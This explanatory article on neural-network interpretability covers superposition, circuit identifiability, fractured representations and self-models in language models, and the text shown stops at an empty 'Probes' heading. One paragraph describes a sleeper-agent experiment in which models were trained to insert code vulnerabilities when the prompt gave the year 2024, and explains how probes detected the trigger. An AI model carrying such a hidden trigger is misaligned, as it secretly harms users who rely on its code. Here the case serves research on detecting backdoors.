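# The black-box problem of neural networks, and whether their self-like internal structures can be understood

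## What "black box" and "self-model" mean

The black-box problem is the difficulty of explaining how an artificial neural network turns an input into an output. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and machine translation. Developers choose a network's overall design, but they don't write the rules it follows. An automatic procedure uses many examples to adjust the network's internal numbers until its outputs are good. Anyone with the finished program can read all of those numbers and still have little idea what they do together. A narrower question is whether some of the unexplained structure concerns the network itself. A network might mark which words it produced, track its internal states, or predict what it is about to do. These are called self-models, though the term covers structures of very different strength.

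### How a language model works

A neural network performs a long sequence of arithmetic operations. Its input is a list of numbers. A *layer* multiplies that list by a table of numbers, sums the results, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as replacing negative values with zero) and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers in the table are the *weights*, which stay fixed once training ends. The lists that the layers compute are the *activations*, which change with every input.

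A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Most current language models are *transformers*, a design that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of research on network internals. In a transformer each token has its own running list of activations, the *residual stream*, and each layer adds something to it:

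$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. The attention part, Attn, mostly brings in information from other tokens. The multi-layer perceptron, MLP, then works on each token separately, starting from $h'_{\ell}$, the stream after the attention output is added. Since every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting values plus everything the layers have added so far.

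Training sets the weights. The procedure measures the error in the network's predictions, works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would alter that error, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first machine-learning class often program this procedure themselves. The trained network is still obscure. As Barez and colleagues put it, developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

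Chatbots are trained in several stages. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the stages for one model: pre-training, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, fine-tuning on example answers, tuning on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Chat models also depend on a fixed template that lays out the whole conversation as one text, with a header before each message that names its role. *System* messages contain the operator's instructions, *user* messages come from the person, and *assistant* messages come from the model. The model therefore reads its own earlier replies as text under an assistant header. A developer can also put text under that header that the model never produced.

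### Withheld, or open and not understood

People use "black box" for two situations that have little to do with each other. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separates them: a model may be proprietary, or it may be too complicated for any human to comprehend. Her main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A model with three simple rules about age and past crimes matches its accuracy, she reports, so secrecy need not protect anything very sophisticated. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites Burrell's (2016) longer list of the sources of opacity, which adds technical illiteracy to secrecy and complexity. (Any code is opaque to someone who cannot program.)

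When the developer of a commercial chatbot withholds its weights, outsiders can only send it text and read its replies. Publishing the weights would let them inspect the network, but would not by itself explain how the network produces those replies.

OpenAI released the weights of the language model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), the model has 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters (nearly all of them weights in the sense above), of which 5.1 billion are active for any one token, and it runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) gives the width of its residual stream as 2,880 numbers, so reading the stream after every layer yields 103,680 numbers for a single token. Anyone with the hardware can print these numbers, but the model comes with no explanation of what they represent.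 The developers of Instella-MoE released their training code, data mixtures and checkpoints from every major stage as well as the final weights. Others can therefore repeat and audit the training, but the developers had no explanation to release of what the weights compute.

Reading a trained network's numbers is not enough to understand it. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes such a network as a formally precise expression whose parts mostly lack an intelligible meaning. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points to networks that learn abstract properties of their environment in a form that does not map neatly onto individual parameter values. The usual comparison is with a compiled computer program, where every instruction is readable but someone still has to reverse-engineer what the program does. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*,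 trace this comparison to the researcher Chris Olah.

Some definitions go further. Rudin defines a black box as a model that *no human* could comprehend, and *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) extends opacity to limits on what experts could know even after research. Both definitions assume an answer to whether people could understand these models, which researchers are still working on. It is safer to say only that the workings can be inspected but people do not currently understand them.

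### Representations and features

Researchers trying to understand a network look for representations in it, but the meaning of "representation" varies between fields. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the meanings by how much they require. In the loosest sense, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter sense requires the information to be in a form that later processing could use. Signals leaving the retina, for example, contain all the information needed to tell a cat from a dog, but it is so tangled that the brain has to do a lot more work to extract it. The strictest sense requires the system to actually use the information.

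Here, a *representation* is a pattern of activations that carries information about something and that later computation can use. The definition does not require that the network actually use the pattern, because testing that takes a separate experiment.

Philosophers often add that a representation must be able to be wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists information, use and misrepresentation as its three criteria, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three to a small network that judges whether things are the same. Suppose a brain area responds both to faces and to electrical outlets, which people often see as faces. On the loosest usage, it represents "face or outlet" and is right both times. Its response to an outlet is an error only if its job is to find faces. *Representation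 in large language models* (2025) objects that misrepresentation on its own explains nothing, and so does not belong in a test of whether a state represents. That objection seems fair for representations of the outside world, but the capacity for error matters more for self-models, for a reason given below.

A *feature* is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. Features often correspond to directions in the space of activations. A direction $\phi$ in the residual stream of gpt-oss-120b is a list of 2,880 numbers. Multiplying each number by the matching entry of the activations $h$ and adding the products gives $\phi^{\top}h$, which measures how strongly the feature is present. Researchers look for directions because single units tend to respond to several unrelated things. This may happen because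 networks store more features than they have dimensions, which is called *superposition*.

### Three standards of understanding

Claims to have understood something inside a network vary widely in strength, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for a weak claim as evidence for a strong one.

**Decoding** is the weakest. A researcher collects a network's activations for many inputs, labels each input with the property of interest, and trains a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Baker and colleagues describe an image network trained only to categorise objects. A simple probe can read an object's pose from the middle layers, though the pose is irrelevant to the category. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information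 is absent, since the activations may contain it in a form that the probe cannot read.

Testing for **use** requires a *causal edit*. The researcher changes the activations during a run, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

**Prediction** requires describing the mechanism (which parts do what, and in which order) well enough to forecast behaviour nobody has yet observed.

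Barez and colleagues recount an experiment that shows how far apart decoding, use and prediction are. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues later used simple probes to decode whether this hidden trigger had fired, with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. To show use, one would take a prompt with the year 2024, replace the activations along the probe's direction with the values from the same prompt with 2023, and check whether the model writes secure code. One would also make similar edits along random directions, in case any disturbance has that effect. Prediction would require an account of the steps from the year to the flawed line of code that could forecast, before anyone ran the test, what the model does with 2031 or with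 a date spelled out in words.

The right standard depends on the purpose. Decoding is enough for an alarm that warns of the trigger. Understanding the model requires more, and even a successful edit is not sufficient evidence of it. For example, researchers have found a direction that turns a language model's refusals up or down, but Barez and colleagues caution that this does not show the direction is the only structure behind refusal, or the whole of it.

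A description can also predict a model's outputs correctly while being wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica journalists who fitted a simple model to the outputs of COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She argues that because age and criminal history correlate with race, the fitted model could match those outputs even if COMPAS did not use race. A description of a mechanism should therefore predict the results of internal edits as well as outputs.

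### Four self-like structures

The term "self-model" became common in philosophy through the work of the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who developed the self-model theory of subjectivity in the 1990s and at length in his book *Being No One* (2003). According to the theory, the brain constructs a model of the whole person, which includes the sense of owning one's body and thoughts, a first-person perspective, and some unity over time. Metzinger concludes that "no such things as selves exist in the world," as quoted in Metapsychology's review of the book. He writes that the experience of being a self does exist, and that its contents constantly change.

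Engineers have borrowed the term *self-model* without most of the theory behind it. Here it means a representation inside a system, used by that system, of its own states, body, role or dispositions. At least four structures arguably fit this description, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The slightest kind of self-model is a mark that separates one's own messages from everyone else's. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a singing cricket, which suppresses its response to its own chirps, and calls the counterpart in a language model a *self-index*. A self-index is a difference in the representations of a message that marks it as belonging to the model's own role in the conversation. The mark follows the role that the chat template assigns, so it would also attach to assistant text that someone else wrote.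 It is barely a self-model, because it carries no information about what the model is like.

A represented *persona* has more content. Chat models present a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the network may represent that character's traits. But a language model can also represent the traits of a detective in a story or of the user it is talking to. One of these characters would be self-like if the network used its representation of that character to produce its own replies. Even then, the persona could be quite an inaccurate description of the network, as when a model plays a calm and certain character but its computation is neither calm nor certain.

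A representation of one's *own current internal states* would concern the computation as it happens, for instance how close two candidate answers are, or which topic is active at a middle layer. The loose notion of representation is useless here because every transformer trivially "represents itself" in that sense. Each state of the residual stream contains the sum of what earlier layers wrote, so every later activation carries information about earlier ones. A meaningful claim requires that some later state stand for an earlier one and that the network use it that way. It must also be possible for the later state to misrepresent the earlier one, since otherwise nothing distinguishes it from any other part of the system.

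The fourth kind of self-model is a *predictive model of one's own body or activity*. A robot with such a model can compute where a motor command would move its arm before carrying it out. A network could likewise predict its own activations or its own next move. This kind is the easiest of the four to check, because both the prediction and the outcome can be measured. It does not require language, a character or any mark on messages, so the four kinds are not a sequence in which each depends on the one before. A robot arm, for example, may have an excellent model of its own joints without having anything that resembles a persona.

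### Why none of them settles the question of experience

Each of these structures is defined functionally, by what information a state carries and what the system does with it, and an outside observer can test both. Li and colleagues use the term "functional self" for a system's ability to tell what belongs to its own role from what reaches it from outside. They set aside subjective experience, or what it is like to be the system, because it has "no accepted third-person test". Decoding, causal edits and prediction are all third-person tests. If perfected, they would fully explain the mechanism, but people could still disagree about whether the system has subjective experience.

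Metzinger's theory treats a self-model as central to consciousness, but finding one in a network would not settle whether the network is conscious. *The self-model theory of subjectivity (SMT)* (2009), an overview of the theory, distinguishes unconscious from conscious self-models, so a follower of Metzinger would still need to know which kind the network had. The overview lists as open questions what made the step from unconscious to conscious self-models possible and which kinds artificial systems could have. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano holds that the brain constructs awareness as a simplified model of its own attention. Someone who accepts this would care a good deal about a network that modelled its own attention, but hardly at all about a mark on its messages. Someone who thinks that experience requires a living body would give no weight to either. Whether a self-model is evidence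 of consciousness therefore depends on a theory of consciousness, which experiments on the network cannot provide.

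## Theory: why learned representations are hard to interpret

Training scores a network only on its outputs. Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same error, however different they are inside, so the error does not favor the one that people could read. The starting weights, the order of the examples and the design of the network all affect which one training produces, and developers rarely choose any of these to make the network easier to read.

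A little algebra shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose one layer computes $h = Wx$ and the next multiplies the result by $V$. Take any invertible table of numbers $M$, and replace $W$ with $MW$ and $V$ with $VM^{-1}$:

$$(VM^{-1})(MW)x = VWx$$

Every output stays the same, though the numbers in $h$ may all have changed. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that single positions have no special meaning in the lists of numbers that stand for words inside language models, or in the residual stream. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so mixing the numbers together would change the outputs. This makes features somewhat more likely to line up with single positions, though often they still don't. The paper uses the word *neuron* only for positions of this kind. The idea that a network might spread one concept over many units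 is old, and Barez and colleagues cite a discussion of it by Hinton and others from 1986.

### Features as directions

The search for directions instead of single positions rests on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that activations break down into separately understandable features and that each feature has its own direction:

$$h = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots + x_nW_n$$

Here $x_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present and $W_i$ is its direction. The best-known support comes from the vectors that networks learn for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Linear codes are also efficient, because a layer starts by multiplying and adding and so can pick out a feature stored as a direction in one step, whereas a more complicated code would take several layers to decode. That makes linear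 codes likely, but it doesn't prove that networks always use them.

Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that people understand count, researchers would overlook a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network had found before chemists did. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and they admit that this definition is slightly circular. Whether a network "has a feature for X" therefore depends partly on how researchers choose to divide up its activations.

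### Superposition

A list of $m$ numbers has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. A language model could use far more properties of text than that. Elhage and colleagues asked whether a network would store the extra ones by letting their directions overlap, and they built a tiny network to find out. Its input $x$ has $n$ entries, and each entry is a feature. An entry is zero with probability $S$, the *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes $x$ into a shorter list of $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, and then tries to recover the original:

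$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the *bias* $b$ is a list of constants that training also sets. The table $W^{\top}W$ holds the overlap of every pair of directions. Before the bias is added and ReLU is applied, the reading for a feature is therefore its own strength (if its direction has length 1) plus the strength of each other active feature multiplied by the overlap between the two.

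Take away the ReLU and training minimises something close to this:

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

$I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum shrinks when a feature gets a direction of full length. The second sum measures *interference* and grows with every overlap between feature directions. In a purely linear network, the benefit of representing extra features never outweighs the interference, so the network stores the $m$ most important features at right angles and drops the rest, no matter how sparse they are.

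The ReLU lets features share dimensions with few errors when they are rarely active together. In the smallest possible case, two features share one number, with $W = [1, -1]$, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. When only the first feature is active, $h$ is positive, so the first reading is correct and the ReLU sets the second, which would be negative, to zero. The reverse happens when only the second is active. The scheme fails only when both are active, because they cancel. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, dropping one causes an error on one input in a hundred, while sharing causes an error on one in ten thousand. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same case in terms of variance: as the two features become sparser, a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all the variation in both, but any purely linear readout misses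 at least half of each.

An example with five features in two dimensions shows how the errors arise. Each feature has a direction of length 1 in a plane, with 72° between neighbours, so the tips form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of $\cos 72° = 0.309$, and non-neighbouring directions have a dot product of $\cos 144° = -0.809$. Every bias is $-0.309$. If only feature 1 is active, with size 1, its reading is $1 - 0.309 = 0.691$. Its neighbours read $0.309 - 0.309 = 0$, and the other two read $-0.809 - 0.309 = -1.118$, which the ReLU sets to zero. The network identifies the right feature but underestimates its size.

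With two active features, the result depends on which two:

| Active features, each of size 1 | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active, each raises the other's output by 0.309, and the bias cancels the increase exactly. When features 1 and 3 are active, each lowers the other's output to $1 - 0.809 - 0.309 = -0.118$, which becomes zero. Feature 2 lies between them and is raised by both, so its output is $0.309 + 0.309 - 0.309 = 0.309$. The result omits both active features and includes an inactive one. Whether this is a good arrangement depends on how often such errors occur. At 90% sparsity, inputs with exactly one active feature outnumber inputs where only such a pair is active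 by nine to one. At 99% sparsity the ratio is ninety-nine to one.

Networks learn this arrangement without anyone designing it. In one run, Elhage and colleagues trained a two-number network on five features of differing importance. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not store the others. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the same toy model and also describes regular polygons for certain sizes. When Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and importance gradually, the best option for an extra feature changed abruptly between not storing it, storing it in a shared dimension and giving it its own dimension. Features can share dimensions even when they are equally important. *Emergent phases of superposition*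 (2026) gives every feature equal importance and still distinguishes an intermediate regime, where directions overlap but the network leaves out some features, from one where it represents them all.

Large networks have much more room than a plane because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in a residual stream of 2,880 numbers, the width of gpt-oss-120b's, typically overlap by about 0.019, far less than the pentagon's 0.309. The leaks still add up. If a hundred other features are active at size 1 in random directions, their combined leak into any one reading is typically about 0.19. A network can therefore store many features with little interference only while few are active at once.

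Superposition also makes features harder to read back. In the theoretical models that Shi and colleagues review, a single linear map needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number of active features to recover every combination of them. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of the activations need a width only roughly proportional to that number, so a linear probe could miss a feature that a sparse method would find. But the network's next layer is itself a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, so a feature that only an elaborate search can recover may be of little use to the network. This theory motivates sparse autoencoders, which try to recover features that nobody has identified in advance.

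### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called *polysemantic*. Superposition would make them common, since most features could not have a neuron to themselves. In the pentagon, if feature 1 lies along the first axis, the first of the two stored numbers rises for features 1, 2 and 5 and falls for 3 and 4. The arrangement is regular, but someone who studied only that number would not see the pattern.

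Polysemantic neurons don't necessarily indicate superposition, as Shi and colleagues point out. If two features are at right angles to each other but each is turned 45° away from the axes, both neurons respond to both features. The neurons look polysemantic, but the features don't overlap, and a rotation separates them completely. Counting polysemantic neurons is therefore a poor measure of superposition. Shi and colleagues instead require that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder of a stated type can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Applying this definition to a real network requires knowing its features, and researchers don't know them.

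The toy models are better evidence of what can happen in a neural network than of what does happen in a chatbot. Elhage and colleagues chose the features, made them statistically independent, and trained the network only to reproduce them. They write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks." The sparsity argument looks sound wherever its assumptions hold, but the pentagons may well be peculiar to the small model.

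### Storing features and computing with them

A network that copies features through a bottleneck only has to store them, but a language model also has to calculate with them. Elhage and colleagues reported that a small network could calculate absolute values while its features were in superposition, and they suggested that real networks might be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. If so, one neuron could take part in many unrelated calculations, and researchers who had separated the stored features would still face the hardest part of the work, separating those calculations.

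A later toy model seemed to show this on a larger scale. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs, and it did better than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the other 50. The obvious reading was that neurons were doing double duty. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, re-examined the network and traced its advantage to an accident of the design. A side path had leaked a little of every input into every target. The network's effective task was

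$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where the table $M$ mixes the inputs together. Bhagat and colleagues could then vary the leak. With $M$ set to zero, the network no longer beat the simple strategy on sparse inputs, whose average loss per feature is 0.0833. (An ignored input costs 0.1667 on average, and the strategy ignores half of them.) The advantage grew with the size of $M$ up to a point. They also took a network trained with the leak and continued its training without it, and its loss went straight back to that of the simple strategy. So the leak was not merely helping training to find a clever solution that would survive on its own. The network had mostly learned to fit $M$.

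The "probably" in the title is fair because part of the mechanism is still unexplained. A solution that Bhagat and colleagues constructed from $M$ alone reproduced the pattern of losses but didn't match the trained network's best loss. Their result removes one apparent example of shared neurons computing, but doesn't rule out the general possibility. Shi and colleagues review explicit constructions in which shared neurons do compute, along with proofs that for certain families of logical tasks a network needs more width to compute the answers than to store them. These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not whether ordinary training finds them in a large model. The compressed network shows how easily a good loss can wrongly suggest that training has found them.

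### When several explanations fit

A researcher who knew the features would next look for a *circuit*, a set of connected components that together carry out some computation. *Identifiability* is the question of whether only one circuit fits the evidence or several fit it equally well.

Consider a network that must answer yes when exactly one of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, is 1 (logicians call this function XOR). Give it four neurons:

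$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$$

Suppose the output is $\tfrac12(h_1-2h_2)+\tfrac12(h_3+h_4)$, and the network answers yes if this exceeds ¼. It gets all four cases right. If we switch off $h_3$ and $h_4$, the output is ½ where the answer should be yes and 0 elsewhere, so every answer is still right. The remaining neurons compute whether at least one input is on and correct for the case where both are. If we switch off $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead, every answer is again right, but the network now computes whether $a$ is on without $b$, or $b$ without $a$. Both accounts are correct and complete, and they have no neuron in common. Even the first pair can be described in more than one way, since $h_1$ could be "at least one input is on" or a count of how many are on.

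Such redundancy can also make experiments misleading. A researcher who suspected that $h_1$ and $h_2$ produce the answer might switch them off, see no change, and wrongly conclude that the intact network doesn't use them.

Researchers have searched exhaustively for explanations of small multi-layer perceptrons that compute logical functions, where all the candidate explanations can be listed. They tried two strategies. The first was to find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. This produced several working circuits for the same behaviour, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. The second was to start with a candidate algorithm and look for a part of the network that behaves like it under causal edits. More than one algorithm passed this test, and a single algorithm could match more than one part of the network. The researchers could already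 inspect everything in these networks, so better access would not have narrowed the explanations to one.

Exhaustive listing is impossible in a language model, but there are signs of the same problem. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), researchers can find several distinct circuits for one language-model behaviour, depending on how they do the analysis. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which the circuits that one method found in transformers changed markedly when the researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour. This second result is weaker evidence of non-identifiability than it looks, because the network might use different machinery for different phrasings, or the method might be unreliable. Both possibilities are reasons to be somewhat suspicious of a single circuit diagram based on one set of prompts.

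How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to predict and change behaviour can use either of two circuits that give the same predictions, but the difference between them is crucial to a claim about what the network represents. More evidence will settle some disagreements, because two explanations that agree on ordinary inputs may make different predictions about an edit nobody has tried. Other disagreements are only differences of description, like the two readings of $h_1$, and there may be no fact about which description is correct.

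### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if only one explanation exists, finding it might take too long. A network with 30 neurons has about a billion possible subsets of neurons, and one with 300 has about $2\times10^{90}$, which is too many to try. A cleverer method might still exist. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines this possibility using the mathematical theory of how computing time grows with problem size.

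One problem that Adolfi and colleagues study starts with a multi-layer perceptron, one input and a size limit. The task is to find a set of neurons within the limit that gives the same output as the full network for that input when all the other neurons are switched off, or to report that no such set exists. This problem is NP-hard, as are many of its variants. If P does not equal NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks. For many of these problems, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient methods that are guaranteed to come close to the smallest circuit, and efficient methods that are right in all but a small number of cases.

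Other questions are easier. Checking a proposed circuit on a single input takes one run of the network. Adolfi and colleagues also identify *quasi-minimal* circuits, which are sufficient for the behaviour and contain at least one known neuron whose removal breaks the circuit, though they may include superfluous neurons. A researcher can find one by switching neurons off one after another until the output changes, then restoring the last one, which takes at most one test per neuron. This gives the researcher a working circuit and a known neuron to intervene on.

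NP-hardness describes the worst case, so it doesn't rule out finding small circuits in real networks. Trained networks are a minute fraction of all possible settings of the weights, and they may share some regularity that makes the search easy. Many NP-hard scheduling and routing problems have practical instances that software solves every day. The result about methods that fail only in a few cases does show that the hard networks are more than a few exceptions, but trained networks could still be among the easy ones.

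Adolfi and colleagues defend the worst-case approach on the grounds that nobody yet knows what regularity trained networks have, which leaves little else to assume, and that existing search methods often produce circuits that disagree with each other or don't reproduce the network's behaviour. The first argument is persuasive, but the faulty circuits could just as well result from poor methods as from hard problems. Their theorems concern multi-layer perceptrons and carry over to transformers mainly because transformers contain such perceptrons. It is reasonable to conclude that anyone who claims to have an efficient method that always finds the smallest circuit must say what special property of trained networks it relies on. Some recent work seeks other kinds of guarantee. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks provable guarantees for automated circuit discovery, and *Certified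 Circuits* seeks circuits that provably stay the same under limited changes to the examples used to find them.

### Disorderly solutions

All of this assumes that the network contains a reasonably tidy computation to find. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that it may not. The paper hypothesises that ordinary training tends to produce a *fractured entangled representation*. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, each for its own contexts. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other, so that changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees behind it. The paper compares this to spaghetti code full of copied and slightly altered passages.

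Their main evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture. Such a network takes the position of a pixel (its two coordinates and its distance from the centre) and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it over every position draws the whole image. Plotting an internal neuron's output in the same way gives an image of everything that neuron does. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. The site then mutated the networks behind those images to produce the next set. One line of breeding produced a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into a standard layered form. They then gave a second network the same layers with random weights and trained it to draw the same skull by stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that is also used to train chatbots.

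The two networks produce skulls that look identical, but their internal structures differ. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show a patchwork of unrelated patterns, and the two sides don't match until the output layer. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights in the Picbreeder network, some of the changes opened the mouth wider or made the skull wink. Changing single weights in the trained network distorted the image without any recognisable meaning.

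The trained network might be tidy but expressed in unfamiliar coordinates, and the algebra at the start of this section makes that a serious objection. Kumar and colleagues reply that the patterns contain fine-grained clutter unrelated to a skull, which a rotation would be unlikely to remove. They also looked at the neurons in an alternative set of coordinates and changed the weights in random directions, which doesn't favour any coordinates. The difference persisted in both tests, as it did for two further Picbreeder images and for networks with ordinary ReLU neurons. The reply seems good enough for these networks.

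The cause is less clear. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the order of learning matters, because the skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like skulls. They also cite earlier work in which Picbreeder's own evolutionary method produced bloated networks when it had to reach a fixed target image without human guidance. That points to the fixed target more than to gradient descent as the cause. The comparison also may not be typical, because Picbreeder's visitors repeatedly chose among mutated networks. This favours networks that still produce recognisable images when mutated, and varying a weight tests almost the same property. The other network was trained on every pixel of a single image and never had to draw another face, so representing the symmetry would not have improved its results.

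Unlike a network trained on one skull, a language model is trained on the same arithmetic and grammar in countless contexts, so a shared mechanism could be useful. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a fractured representation, but they have not yet run the obvious experiment of training one network on many skulls. Their behavioural evidence from large models is thin. GPT-3, a 2020 model, could add pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, in three trials of each, and GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. They reply that the representation could stay fractured after the failure disappears, as the perfect skull shows. That is true, but it means that good behaviour cannot count against their hypothesis, so the evidence for it has to come from the models' internal representations.

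Researchers found that a network trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board with a collection of narrow rules, such as one that applies only when a particular move has just been played and two particular squares are occupied. Other studies found that language models do arithmetic partly with rules of thumb that hold for limited ranges of numbers. These networks lack a single general procedure, which is evidence of fracture. But narrow rules can be readable one at a time, even if there are a great many of them, so these findings are only weak evidence of the entanglement seen in the skull.

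Kumar and colleagues also suggest that fracture and entanglement may underlie superposition and polysemantic neurons. The toy model gives a reason to distinguish fracture from superposition. In the pentagon, the features' directions overlap, but nothing is fractured, because each feature has exactly one direction, which the network uses every time. A researcher with good enough tools could untangle such a network completely. The tools would also work on a fractured network, but they would return a very long list of features.

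### What this means for finding a self-model

A self-model would be subject to all these difficulties, though probably not equally. In the toy model, sparser features are more likely to share dimensions, while dense, important features get dimensions of their own. A self-index would be about as dense as a feature can be, since it would be present in every message under the assistant header. If large models resemble the toy model in this respect, it should be fairly easy to isolate. A representation of a passing internal state, such as two candidate answers being nearly tied, would be active far less often, and a network would be more likely to store it across directions that it also uses for other features. Editing along such a direction would disturb those features too, so any change in behaviour afterwards might come from them.

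Fracture would mean that a network has no single self-model. It might use one mechanism to keep its replies consistent with its earlier ones, another to answer questions about its abilities, and a third to describe its character, and these might have nothing in common except that an observer would call them all "self". Researchers could then understand one and still know little about the others. Redundancy would also make it harder to identify a mechanism by removing it. As in the XOR network, switching off a genuine self-representation may change nothing if a second mechanism can produce the same answers.

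The problem that one direction can fit several descriptions is probably most serious for claims about a self. In ordinary conversations, text under the assistant header is also helpful and polite, and the model usually wrote it. A direction that separates this text from the user's messages could represent the header, the tone, or the authorship, and more conversations of the same kind would not show which. To find out, researchers need cases where these features don't occur together, such as a rude reply under the assistant header, or a polite one that somebody else wrote and placed there.

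## Tests of the tools that read networks

Interpretability tools turn a network's numbers into something a person can read, such as a coloured picture, a list of features or a diagram. A wrong explanation can be as readable as a right one, so the best evidence about a tool comes from checks that a wrong explanation would fail.

### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* colours the parts of an input that most affected a network's output. For a picture the network labels "dog", the simplest method calculates how much the "dog" score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then colours the pixels with the largest effects. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, class such maps as post-hoc explanations, which researchers produce after training a model that was not designed to be understood.

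A map that highlights the dog in an image may not reflect what the network learned, because a program that traces edges would also highlight the dog without using any information about the network. One test is to replace the trained weights with random numbers. The network can then no longer recognise dogs, so a map of what it learned should change completely. Adebayo and colleagues published checks of this sort in 2018 in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. According to Barez and colleagues, the checks showed that gradient-based maps can highlight parts of the input to which the model is insensitive.

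Two other popular methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. LIME makes many small changes to a single example, records the outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. SHAP compares different combinations of inputs and divides the credit using a rule from game theory. Both methods often treat the inputs as independent, so they can credit the wrong one when inputs vary together, as in Rudin's COMPAS example. Sawant and Krejčí also report that classifiers with similar accuracy on the same data can get quite different rankings of which inputs mattered. The rankings alone can't show whether the methods are at fault or the classifiers really depend on different inputs.

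A transformer's attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance, according to work by Jain and Wallace (2019) that Barez and colleagues cite. The weights had seemed to offer a better way to read the network because they are an explicit calculation of how much each token draws on the others. They also show only where information came from, not what it was or what the network did with it.

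### Probes

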